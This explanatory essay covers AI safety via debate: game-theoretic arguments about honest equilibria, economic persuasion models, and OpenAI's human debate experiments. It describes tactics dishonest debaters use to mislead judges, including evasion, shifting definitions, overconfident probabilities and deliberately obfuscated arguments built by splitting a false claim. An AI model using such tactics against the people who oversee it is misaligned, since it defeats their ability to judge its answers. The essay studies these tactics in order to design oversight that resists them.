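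Demski also saw an advantage in letting both debaters be honest. When debaters must give different answers, one of them usually has to defend a worse one. If developers had a tool that could detect lying inside a neural network, they could not simply penalise lies, because that would punish a debater for doing its job. Under Demski's scheme they could penalise lies, provided that the second debater may resign without giving its own answer. However, honest debaters concede as soon as they can, so they get little practice at refuting lies.

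Researchers have since tried other ways of making debate less competitive. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of language models look for mistakes in another model's responses. When instructed to win, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better of their two models working alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to missed errors. When instructed to add missing evidence and accept each other's correct points, the pairs did slightly better than the single model on average.

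The models were not trained on the rewards, so this is evidence about instructions. In the paper's theory, each cooperative debater gets a larger reward when its message carries more information about the correct answer. Someone would have to know the correct answer to give that reward, but debate is meant for cases where the judge doesn't know it. Kovařík's objection therefore still applies to any shared reward that depends on the judge's opinion.

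### Whether honesty already pays under zero-sum rewards

Rohin Shah asked in the comments why Demski needed a new scoring scheme. He argued that if every dishonest argument has a defeater, a debater that sticks to honest arguments can always answer a dishonest one, so honesty is already an equilibrium in an ordinary debate, where the judge picks a winner at the end.

Demski replied that honesty also limits a debater, because it has no honest reply to an honest argument. A debater facing a sound case for 92 can concede and certainly lose, or invent an objection. If the opponent refutes the objection, the debater can invent another, and it may win if the debate ends just after it has spoken. Demski put the chances of winning this way at about even. The two-point penalty was supposed to stop this behaviour.

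Shah answered that the losing debater's persistence gave the first debater no reason to lie. If the debaters take turns, the first can still do best by telling the truth, and people can use its answer whatever the second does. If they answer simultaneously, he expected both to tell the truth. He also found a fault in the new scheme that Demski agreed was "really bad". The first debater might open with a lie, and the second might concede because it expected a false reply to its honest objection.

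Demski then accepted that the ordinary rules have an honest equilibrium, in which the first debater tells the truth and the second concedes, but he considered it very weak. If the second debater can keep the argument going and get the last word half the time, it loses nothing by lying. Scoring each turn with one point for the winner and minus one for the loser does not help much, because a debater that lies then gains a point and at worst loses it again. If opponents sometimes miss a lie, training will favour debaters that lie whenever they would otherwise have to concede.

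How much this matters depends on how long false replies can continue. Shah distinguished three situations:

- If the false replies run out before the debate ends, the honest debater gets the last word and wins, so honesty is the only equilibrium.
- If they never run out, honesty is one equilibrium among several.
- If most run out but some do not, honesty usually pays, but a dishonest strategy will sometimes do just as well.

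Shah also argued that an honest first debater always wins if the debate has no length limit and the true answer rests on a finite set of claims that, like the sums in the list example, can be split into smaller ones until the judge can check them. The debater can answer every challenge by splitting the claim further.

Demski accepted this if the rules require the opponent to dispute one of the supporting claims. Otherwise the opponent can build a separate case. In his example, the first debater argues that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. The second argues that 2 + 3 is 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less, which is 5. When asked which of the first debater's steps is wrong, the second replies that it does not know, but that its own argument shows there must be a mistake somewhere. It can then defend 2 + 3 = 6 in the same way, and never reach a claim that exposes the error.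 Shah's remedy was to have the debaters explore both arguments in parallel, which takes twice as much work. So a debater with a finite justification benefits from giving it only if the opponent has to address it.

### Plato's lunch

Shah had also claimed that Demski's assumption about defeaters reintroduced factored cognition. He reasoned that if every bad argument can be exposed, every correct answer must have supporting claims that a person can verify one by one.

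Demski objected with a question about what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose Plato had fish, but no surviving evidence could establish this. "Fish" is the correct answer, yet no argument supports it, however long the debate. The opponent can point out that the debater has given no reason to believe it, and that reply has no defeater. A true answer can therefore lose even if every bad argument has a defeater.

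Shah agreed that debate would not produce the answer "fish". But the debaters could not reasonably believe that answer, so he would want them to say that nobody can know, or to guess at a typical meal for an ancient Greek. If an opponent claimed to know better, the honest debater could challenge it to explain how it knew. Shah realised that he had been treating an honest answer as one whose supporting arguments eventually have no defeaters. Demski was willing to define honesty roughly this way, but not correctness.

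A commenter who had worked on OpenAI's debate rules raised a different objection. If the judge cannot trust any supporting claim, most debates on hard questions will end in a bad answer, because a long argument will nearly always contain a false claim. Demski responded by distinguishing false claims that an opponent could refute in one honest reply from those that would take a long debate to expose. He expected training to eliminate the easily refuted ones sooner, after which a judge could start to trust claims that would be easy to refute if false. Developers could then freeze the trained debaters and use them to help the judge recognise subtler errors in the next round of training. He did not claim to know how to carry out the initial training.

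Demski conceded that the benefit of his scoring scheme required "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall", and added a note to the post saying he had not given much of an argument for it. Shah conceded that the assumption about defeaters does not imply factored cognition.

### When every argument has a persuasive reply

The assumptions look weird because the scheme is needed only if liars can keep finding persuasive replies. Shah considered the worst case, in which every argument, even an honest one, has a persuasive reply. He argued that no scoring rule could then make honesty the only equilibrium, since the debaters could not use anything in the game to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. He expected that either the first debater would say anything at all and the second would concede, or the two would keep refuting each other until one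 got the last word. Demski agreed.

Training might settle on any equilibrium, so it matters whether honesty is the only one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore counts a set of rules as successful only if the answering debater answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium.

A short proof covers Shah's case and others like it. Suppose one debater defends 92, the other defends 91, and both know which is right. Suppose also that each can make the same statements whichever total is right, and that the judge reacts to those statements in the same way. The chance that 92 wins then depends only on the debaters' strategies. A zero-sum game with a finite number of possible moves has a value, here called *v*. The debater defending 92 can make sure of winning at least a share *v* of the time, and its opponent can prevent it from winning more. At every equilibrium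 it wins exactly that share. Since the game is the same whichever total is right, so is *v*. If the judge rules for 92, Bayes' rule gives

new odds that 92 is right = old odds × *v* / *v* = old odds

If *v* is 70%, then 92 wins 70% of debates whether it is right or wrong, so the verdict carries no information.

Other scoring rules have the same problem if the debaters may choose their answers. Suppose a rule has an equilibrium in which both debaters say 92 when 92 is right. If the moves, reactions and scores are the same when 91 is right, neither debater gains by changing strategy then either, so both saying 92 is still an equilibrium even though the answer is now wrong.

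Individual debaters have no positive reason to be truthful in these conditions. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) shows this for a single speaker who cares only about what the listener does. No matter how the listener responds, the speaker can do just as well with a strategy that ignores the truth.

Chen and colleagues prove the weaker result that, for any judge, competitive debate has an equilibrium in which the messages are uninformative. They allow that debaters may reach a better equilibrium, and cite experiments in which competitive debate helped the judge. But if both debaters know the answer and the conditions of the proof hold, the verdict is uninformative at every equilibrium. So if debate helps such a judge in an experiment, either the truth made some difference to the moves or reactions, or the debaters were not playing their best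 strategies.

In the list example, the judge's reaction depends on the truth. A debater who says the last pair sums to 41 loses if the numbers are 2 and 40, but the same statement would pass if they were 2 and 39. One fact that the judge can check is enough to break the symmetry, as long as the debate reaches it. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) draws a similar contrast for two parties trying to influence a decision. If they can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it, the decision-maker never learns enough to choose correctly every time, whereas fully verifiable information gives the decision-maker everything needed.

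The truth can also affect how hard an argument is to find. Demski thought it safest to assume that for almost any claim, true or false, some string of words would persuade a person to reject it. His remaining hope was that debaters would find honest replies more easily than dishonest ones during training. A debater that had become consistently honest might then stay honest, because its first clumsy attempts at lying would fail and it could not learn to lie well in a single training step. But he thought it would be hard to become confident in this argument's assumptions, and said that spelling it out had made him somewhat less optimistic about debate.

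## What economic models of persuasion say about evidence that can be checked only in part

A judge who cannot follow a whole argument may still check some of the evidence, such as a quotation or the sum of two numbers. Since about 1980, economists have studied what informed people, such as sellers, litigants and lobbyists, choose to show someone who has to make a decision. They worked out when a self-interested party gains by producing evidence and when it does better to keep quiet, which is close to Demski's first question.

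### Why silence counts as bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman may hide any of his data or describe it vaguely, but he cannot say anything false, perhaps because he has to demonstrate the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proved that the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase, as long as the buyer cannot commit to ignoring relevant reports. He noted that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in work on warranties and the disclosure of quality, also published in 1981.

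For example, suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and a buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect. The seller holds a certificate that proves the quality. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would pay the average, 2.5. Sellers with quality 3 or 4 would then do better by showing their certificates. That leaves only qualities 1 and 2 among the silent sellers, so the buyer would pay them 1.5. Now the seller with quality 2 also gains by showing its certificate, and the buyer concludes that silence means quality 1.

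The argument fails if the buyer cannot tell whether the seller has a certificate. Milgrom mentioned this case but did not analyse it. Suppose half the sellers at each quality level have no certificate. Among eight typical sellers, four have no certificate, and their average quality is 2.5. If the sellers with certificates for qualities 1 and 2 also keep quiet, the six silent sellers have an average quality of 13/6, or about 2.17. The seller with quality 2 therefore gains by hiding its certificate.

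| Share of sellers without a certificate | Price a silent seller receives | Certificates that sellers hide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Quality 1 at most |
| 10% | about 1.46 | Quality 1 |
| 50% | about 2.17 | Qualities 1 and 2 |

A debater who says 92 and stops resembles the silent seller. If the judge knows that the debater could easily have given a sum for each half of the list, the judge can treat the omission as a bad sign, which gives debaters a reason to split the list. But a debater can state a false sum as easily as a true one, so the 27 and the 65 are not certificates. In the list example, only the sum of a pair meets Milgrom's assumption that nobody can forge the evidence. Verified quotations, which some later experiments used, come close to meeting it.

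The judge also has to know what evidence the debater could have shown. Nobody has evidence about what Plato ate for lunch, for example, so a judge who assumes the worst when evidence is missing would punish an honest guess as well as a lie. In the bottom row of the table, a seller with quality 4 but no certificate receives only 2.17.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data points but knows how many he has. If the points are all of the same kind, and independent given the product's quality, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the best ones and the buyer assumes that every hidden point is no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a salesman has five test scores, may show two, and shows a 9 and an 8. The buyer should conclude that the other three are at most 8. A buyer who took the 9 and the 8 as typical would overrate the product.

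### Rivals with opposed interests

A listener needs some sophistication for this kind of scepticism, but a second informed party can make up for a lack of it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove the listener's need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking.

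Suppose a rival who gains when the buyer pays less holds a copy of the seller's certificate. A naive buyer pays 2.5 unless someone shows the certificate. The seller shows it when the quality is 3 or 4, and the rival shows it when the quality is 1 or 2, so the buyer always pays the right price without thinking about anyone's motives. If both wanted a high price, both would hide a certificate for quality 1 or 2, and the naive buyer would overpay. Milgrom and Roberts found that in some settings the listener needs both competition and scepticism.

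According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom*, adversarial litigation leads to the truth if both parties have the same information, both can produce verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them prefers the decision that even a naive judge would reach with full information. In AI debate, a zero-sum reward gives the debaters opposed interests, and two copies of one model know roughly the same things. But on the questions people want AI debate for, neither debater can usually produce evidence that settles the matter by itself.

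Competition also helps less when the parties may lack evidence. If the seller and the rival each have a certificate only half the time, the naive buyer pays 2.5 in half of all sales, because the party that would gain from showing a certificate has none. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, describe a 1994 model by H. S. Shin in which two parties dispute how much one owes the other. Each party may have evidence that the amount lies above or below certain levels. In one equilibrium, each reports only the evidence that helps its case, and a third party has to estimate the amount from these reports.

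### Believing a claim unless the rival refutes it

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied informed speakers who can prove only some of what they say. They looked for inference rules that lead the listener to the whole truth even when the listener knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the listener knows that the speakers want different decisions, surprisingly little proof is enough, because one of the speakers always gains by correcting a mistaken conclusion. Glazer and Rubinstein describe the result as an equilibrium in which the listener believes one party unless the other refutes its claim.

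This rule works with weaker evidence than Milgrom's model requires. Whenever a party could gain from a false claim, the rival needs some evidence that could not exist if the claim were true, but does not need to prove what the truth is. Suppose the product has quality 2 and nobody has a certificate. The rival can point to a scratch that appears only on products of quality 1 or 2, which rules out 3 and 4 but does not prove that the quality is 2. If the buyer believes the seller's stated quality unless the rival refutes it, and pays only 1 after a refutation, the seller does best to say 2.

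The rule depends on how often the rival actually has such evidence. Let *c* be the chance that the rival refutes a false claim. A seller with quality 2 who claims 4 receives, on average,

4(1 − *c*) + 1 × *c* = 4 − 3*c*

This is more than 2 whenever *c* is below two thirds. A seller with quality 1 loses nothing by claiming 4 and gains unless refutation is certain, much like Demski's debater who has run out of honest replies. A buyer who expects such bluffs has to discount claims that the rival doesn't refute.

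In AI debate, whether the opponent can refute a claim depends on how far the debaters have broken it down. Adding 2 and 40 refutes the claim that they sum to 41, but if a debater states only that a total is 91, no pair of numbers rules it out. A judge who believed every unrefuted claim would therefore reward the debater for refusing to break claims down. Christiano's rule avoids this by making the judge's trust depend on how many rounds remain.

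In *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, an earlier version of the work, Lipman and Seppi (1992) gave political debates, lobbying and trials as examples. In their setting, a speaker's payoff depends on the listener's decision and not directly on the truth. The same is true of a debater rewarded in training only for winning.

### Two arguments out of five

When a judge has time for only some of the arguments, a debater's choice of which ones to present is itself evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein studied this with a simple example. Five aspects of a question each favour one of two outcomes, and the correct outcome is the one favoured by at least three. Both debaters know which outcome each aspect favours, but the listener does not, and learning about one aspect tells the listener nothing about the others. A debater can prove that an aspect favours its own side, but it cannot lie or show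 an aspect that favours the other side. The listener has time for two arguments in total.

The five aspects can turn out in 32 ways. Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of these lead the listener to the wrong outcome under different rules.

| Form of debate | Wrong outcomes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins with any two arguments | 10 |
| One debater speaks, under the best rule | 4 |
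| Both debaters give one argument at the same time, under the best rule | 5 on average |
| One debater gives an argument and the other answers, under the best rule | 3 |
| One debater claims three aspects without proof and the other tries to disprove one | 0 |

If a single debater can win with any two arguments, it wins wrongly in all ten cases where exactly two aspects favour it. The best rule for a single speaker accepts two arguments only if both come from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both from aspects 4 and 5. A debater with three aspects in its favour always has two in the same group, so it never loses wrongly. A debater with only two wins wrongly in four of the ten cases.

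If the other debater may answer, the best rule specifies which replies count.

| One debater shows that this aspect favours it | The other wins only by showing that this aspect favours it instead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose Alice shows aspect 1 and Bob answers with aspect 3. Bob would have won with aspect 2, so the listener concludes that aspect 2 also favours Alice. She now has two aspects to Bob's one, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of the remaining two favours her, so the listener rules for her. Alice would also have won if she had shown aspect 3 and Bob had answered with aspect 1. So aspects 1 and 3 are not good answers to each other, although both carry the same amount of information.

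People seem to draw similar conclusions from what a debater leaves out. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine debating whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that it had worsened in Bangkok, and the students could reply with one city where it had improved. Half chose Manila, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels were each chosen by at most 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein's explanation is that a debater who answers Bangkok with any city other than Manila seems to admit that Manila supports the opponent.

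An AI debate fits Glazer and Rubinstein's assumption that the listener has limited time, but few of their other assumptions. Real considerations differ in weight and often depend on each other, and the debaters may not know them all. Both debaters also have to know which replies the judge will count. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that a listener who can choose freely after hearing the arguments has no reason to depart from the rule in the table. But the same game has another equilibrium that produces seven mistakes, so a judge and two debaters could settle on a worse convention.

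They mentioned the error-free rule only in a comment, because they were interested in arguments and counterarguments. Under this rule, Alice names three aspects and claims that they all favour her. Bob wins only if he proves that one of them favours him. If three aspects do favour Alice, she can name those and he cannot win, but if fewer do, at least one of her claims is false and Bob can prove that. The listener checks at most one fact and always reaches the correct outcome. When the opponent is fully informed, three unproved claims are more useful to this listener than two proved ones.

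### Debate as a selection of true facts

None of these models was about AI, but Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled AI debate directly in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their simplest version, which they call feature debate, a long list of basic facts describes the world, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of those facts. Both debaters know all the facts. Each gives an answer, and they take turns revealing one fact each per round for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N facts.

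Kovařík and Carey assume that every fact the debaters reveal is true. They left lies out of the analysis because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge can check one fact per debate. Their judge starts with the correct probability of every possible world and revises it correctly based on the facts shown but, unlike Milgrom's buyer, draws no conclusion from what the debaters leave out.

Each debater's score is the distance between its opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief. If the debaters answer 0.9 and 0.2 and the judge's final belief is 0.7, the first receives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the second receives −0.3. Each debater therefore has an incentive to predict the judge's final belief, which may be far from the truth.

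If the answer depends on no more than N facts, either debater can reveal all of them without help. The judge then reaches the true answer whatever the other debater does, and the true answer is the only optimal one to give. If the answer depends on even one more fact, this is no longer guaranteed. Kovařík and Carey constructed such questions for which the debate's result is as wrong as possible in the worst case, and others for which the average error is one half.

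For many questions, extra rounds help more gradually. One favourable case is a question where every fact is independent evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, and each debater shows its strongest facts first. Suppose the judge starts with even odds on a claim, one striking fact multiplies those odds by 8, and five weaker facts each halve them. With all six facts, the odds are 8/32, a probability of 20%.

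| Rounds of debate | Judge's belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | about 67% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | about 33% |
| 5 | 20% |

The debater defending the claim uses its one good fact immediately, then fills its remaining turns with irrelevant facts. A short debate favours this debater even though neither side has said anything false. In general, the judge's remaining error depends on how much stronger one side's unrevealed evidence is than the other's.

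Kovařík and Carey noted that the judge can use the order of the facts to tell when later facts might reverse its verdict. If debaters lead with their strongest facts, none of a debater's remaining facts can be stronger than its latest one. Suppose that after two of five rounds the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the claim, and the opponent's latest fact halved them. Three more facts from the opponent could at most divide the odds by eight, which would bring them to 1 to 4, so the judge cannot yet stop safely.

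They also considered facts that the debaters can reveal only one binary digit at a time. Suppose the answer can vary by at most L, and each fact can matter only half as much as the one before it. The error after N rounds is then at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. This limit is L/16 after 16 rounds and about L/1,000 after 100.

### Questions that mislead the judge

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which a debate can go badly wrong although every fact shown is true.

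Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, each has a probability of one half, and all ten do hold. In a debate of three rounds, the honest debater can show three of them. The opponent only has to talk about something else. The judge does not know whether the other seven hold, and so gives the claim a probability of 1/128, or less than 1%.

Other questions make the judge's belief unstable. For example, the answer might depend on whether an odd or even number of ten conditions hold. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, the judge stays at 50% until the last one is revealed. If each has only a 1% chance but all ten hold, the judge changes sides after every new fact and is more than 90% confident each time, because another surprise always seems unlikely. Whoever speaks last then has a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest repeating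 a debate with the order reversed. If reversing the order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

A debater can also stall with distracting evidence by revealing an unlikely problem with the true answer. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves the problem. In the vacation debate, the late passport is the problem and the expedited replacement solves it. If the solution has five parts, the honest debater needs five turns to answer one distracting fact, and the judge may run out of patience before then.

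These are worst cases for a judge who has the right probabilities, but Kovařík and Carey warned that they might become normal with a biased judge. Real debaters may also know less than the model assumes, differ in skill, or find ways to manipulate the judge.

The model also leaves out AI debaters' ability to make broad claims that no single fact proves but that the opponent can challenge. Kovařík and Carey thought such claims seemed critical to the success of debate and left them for later work. Glazer and Rubinstein's rule without mistakes suggests how much such claims could help. On the unfair question, the honest debater could claim that all ten conditions hold, the opponent would have to name one that does not, and the judge could settle the matter by checking only that one.

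Debaters could split the odd-or-even question the same way as the list of numbers. A debater who says "odd" would have to say "odd" or "even" for each half of the conditions. If the opponent kept challenging the false half, they would reach a single condition that the judge can check after at most four splits.

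## What debates between people at OpenAI showed

In the list example, an opponent can always trace a false total to a pair of numbers, because a sum can be split into smaller sums and both debaters can add. From mid-2019 to the end of 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI studied whether this also works when people argue in ordinary language. People played both the AI debaters and the judge. The team reasoned that if a layperson could not get honest answers from competing human experts, it would probably also be hard to train a more capable AI system on the layperson's verdicts.

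### Who debated and who judged

Barnes and colleagues took their questions mainly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts (it stays the same). The debaters understood the physics better than the judges, who did not understand it. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team dropped a question about slinkies because none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation for the answer, even though videos had settled what it was.

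At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing or only a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, and the debates still didn't work reliably with smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each question.

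The team then replaced the statistical comparison with a target. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and participants should feel that dishonest answers were at a basic disadvantage. The target was quicker to test, so the team could debate internally and change the rules whenever a dishonest tactic worked.

Small, unblinded trials like these can show that a tactic exists, but not how often it works or that a new rule generally stops it. If a liar gets away with a tactic even once, the rules have a gap. The experimenters knew which side was honest and sometimes took part as debaters, and neither of their two main write-ups reports the number of debates or the share the honest side won.

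The team also told the judges that exactly one debater was honest, which judges would not know in a real AI debate. Barnes and colleagues argued that this setup was enough to make honesty the best strategy, since that only requires an honest debater to beat every dishonest one. They were less sure that it would work in training, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives two dishonest debaters no reason to become a little more honest. Demski had the same worry about the early stages of training.

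In August 2020, Barnes advertised for outsiders who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to read the final round. Recruits from another online service judged poorly, so the team began screening them. A judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which preserved the gap in knowledge between judge and debaters.

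### Evasion and misleading framing

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid giving any reason precise enough to check. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but pretended not to, asked what "varying" meant, and added another question to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Both debaters ended up repeating their most persuasive points instead of narrowing down where they disagreed.

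To fix this, the team required debaters to make explicit claims. In each round, both debaters support their answers at the same time, with two to four claims each, and then list objections to the other's claims. The whole argument has to fit into 250 characters. Each debater then concedes or challenges every objection and, as in Christiano's rule, the rest of the debate covers only one challenged objection. Under these rules, Demski's debater could no longer say 92 and stop. But the rules settle his first question only by requiring justification, so they leave open whether debaters would justify their claims if they had a choice.

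The liar could still waste rounds by repeatedly steering the debate to the same claim. By December 2020, the team had adopted a rule that debaters give up a little of their score to choose which claim to pursue, much like the remedy proposed under Hubinger's post.

Requiring debaters to support their answers with claims does not help if the claims are all true and only the conclusion is wrong. In an invented example, a debater argues that the water level falls when a floating ice cube with a bubble in it melts, because the bubble takes up space below the waterline and the air escapes. Both claims are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. An opponent who must attack one of the two claims cannot expose the error. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer is better given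 the claims made so far, and let debaters pursue it like any other.

Judges compared answers because some claims are hard to label true or false. For example, "The king of France is bald" could be false or meaningless, since France has no king. Comparing answers also lets a debater admit uncertainty, but picking a winner can reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever figure turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

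*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a switch to a scoring rule that measures how strongly the evidence favours each debater's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. It loses about 0.09 points on average, so it does better to give the honest figure.

### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

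Debaters also avoided refutation by changing what their words meant. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice with the air inside it, or the ice alone.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
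|---|---|---|
| Ice and air | No | Yes |
| Ice alone | Yes | No |

The argument needs the claims about the increase and the spilling to both be true under the same meaning, and neither meaning makes both true. But the debate follows only one disputed claim, so the dishonest debater can say it meant the ice alone if the opponent disputes the increase, or the ice and the air if the opponent disputes the spilling. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but in practice this didn't work reliably within 250 characters.

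Cross-examination makes the debater choose a meaning before it knows which one will be convenient. For AI debaters, it works as follows.

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent can later ask that copy a short question, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air.
3. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it does not know which claim the opponent plans to attack.
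4. If the copy consistently answers "ice alone", the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it consistently answers "ice and air", the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases.
5. If the answers vary, the opponent can ask about ten times and show the judge two that contradict each other.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges a debater quotes. If the copy refuses to answer, the opponent can quote the refusal, but Barnes and colleagues could only hope this would be enough against a skilled evader.

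The rules for these debates include an example with prime numbers. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one, 7. Cross-examination makes the debater commit to one meaning of "between", so the opponent knows which mistake to attack.

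Barnes said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP in April 2021 that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many possible branches. Her colleague Chelsea Voss suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater instead. A debater then has to be ready from the start to answer questions about its whole argument, without writing it all out.

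Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team devised substitutes for copying. In one, a debater whose answer surprises the opponent confirms what they meant, and the two replay the debate from that point. In another, which the team had not tried by February 2020, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If the opponent suspects that an answer has shifted, the absent partner comes back, sees only the earlier part of the debate, and answers the same question. The opponent's own partner then tries to guess which answer came from the absent partner, and a correct guess wins the debate. A commenter pointed out that a team with less than an even chance of winning should always call for this test, because a random guess is right half the time.

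Barnes and colleagues had a deeper worry about using cross-examination in training. A debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies but are unpredictable to the opponent, which is also a copy. They thought the resulting game might have no equilibrium, in which case training would not settle on a stable strategy. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement.

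### Arguments with an error that neither side can find

All these remedies depend on the honest debater knowing which claim to attack. Barnes found that this can fail when she played both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she argued that one jet would go farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. As the honest debater, she could not find the faulty step in this argument, even though she was fairly sure the conclusion was wrong because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine.

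By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that dishonest debaters could often deliberately make a long argument containing an error that neither debater could find, although both knew the conclusion was false. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a debater supports a false answer with 100 steps, all of which have to hold. One step is false, and the debate has time to check only one. An opponent who knows which step is false will win, but one who doesn't has to pick at random and has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. If the judge starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound, and the step checked turns out to be true, that confidence should rise only to about 50.3%. A judge who instead trusted every claim the opponent hadn't refuted, as Christiano's norm allows when opponents are capable, would accept the false answer nearly every time.

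More checks help only if there are many errors to find, or if the debaters can check a large part of the argument.

| False steps among 100 | Chance of finding one with 1 random check | Chance with 10 random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | about 67% |
| 50 | 50% | over 99.9% |

Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that a judge could trust a long argument if it was still short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or if its conclusion would hold unless the argument contained many flaws. If the debaters have time to check nearly every step, they may as well write out the whole proof, which a model trained to imitate a human judge could then check.

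### Why the judge cannot simply distrust long arguments

If a judge rejected every long argument that an opponent called flawed, a dishonest opponent could defeat a correct one. Suppose the answer is right and all 100 steps are true. The dishonest opponent can still say what the honest opponent said before, that there is a mistake somewhere but they don't know where. The judge checks one step and finds it correct, which also happens 99% of the time when the argument is flawed. In both debates, the judge has seen a long argument, one confirmed step, and two people who disagree about the rest.

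If the judge accepts long arguments that it cannot fully check, liars have a reason to write them, but if it rejects them, an honest debater gains nothing by presenting a long, sound argument. Asking debaters for probabilities does not help much, because one can say that each step is certain while the other says that each has a 99% chance of being true, and the judge has to tell these claims apart by looking at a single step. When Barnes and Christiano wrote honest arguments for two of their physics questions, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

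The researchers looked for other signs of dishonesty. One possible sign is that an obfuscated argument does not reflect how the debater reached its belief, but the same can be true of an honest argument. An expert often relies on intuition built up over many problems and has to construct a different, longer argument for someone who lacks it.

The honest debater could also say that if its argument had a flaw, the opponent would have found it, but this works only if the judge has reason to believe it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knew at the time. The honest debater shows that the number has smaller factors with a standard test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but to say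 which, the honest debater would have to learn something about where the factors lie. If it could answer such questions repeatedly, it could find the factors. The dishonest debater can also say that the proof contains a mistake it cannot locate.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to succeed, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge that mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. But they saw no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart on the physics questions.

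### Why the liar needs no knowledge of the flaw

The RSA debater does not know the factors, and so does not know which of its two claims is false. Barnes and Christiano show with formal logic that a debater can keep splitting a false claim in this way indefinitely. Take any false claim F and any statement B whose truth neither debater knows. The debater replaces F with two claims:

- If B, then F.
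- If "if B, then F" is true, then F.

Together, the two claims imply F. In formal logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the first claim is false and the second is true if B is true, and the reverse holds if B is false. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether B is true. The debater can split both claims again using new unknown statements. A true claim yields two true claims, so only one of the four is false. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 claims, one of them false, and if every unknown statement is as likely to be true as false, each claim has a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one.

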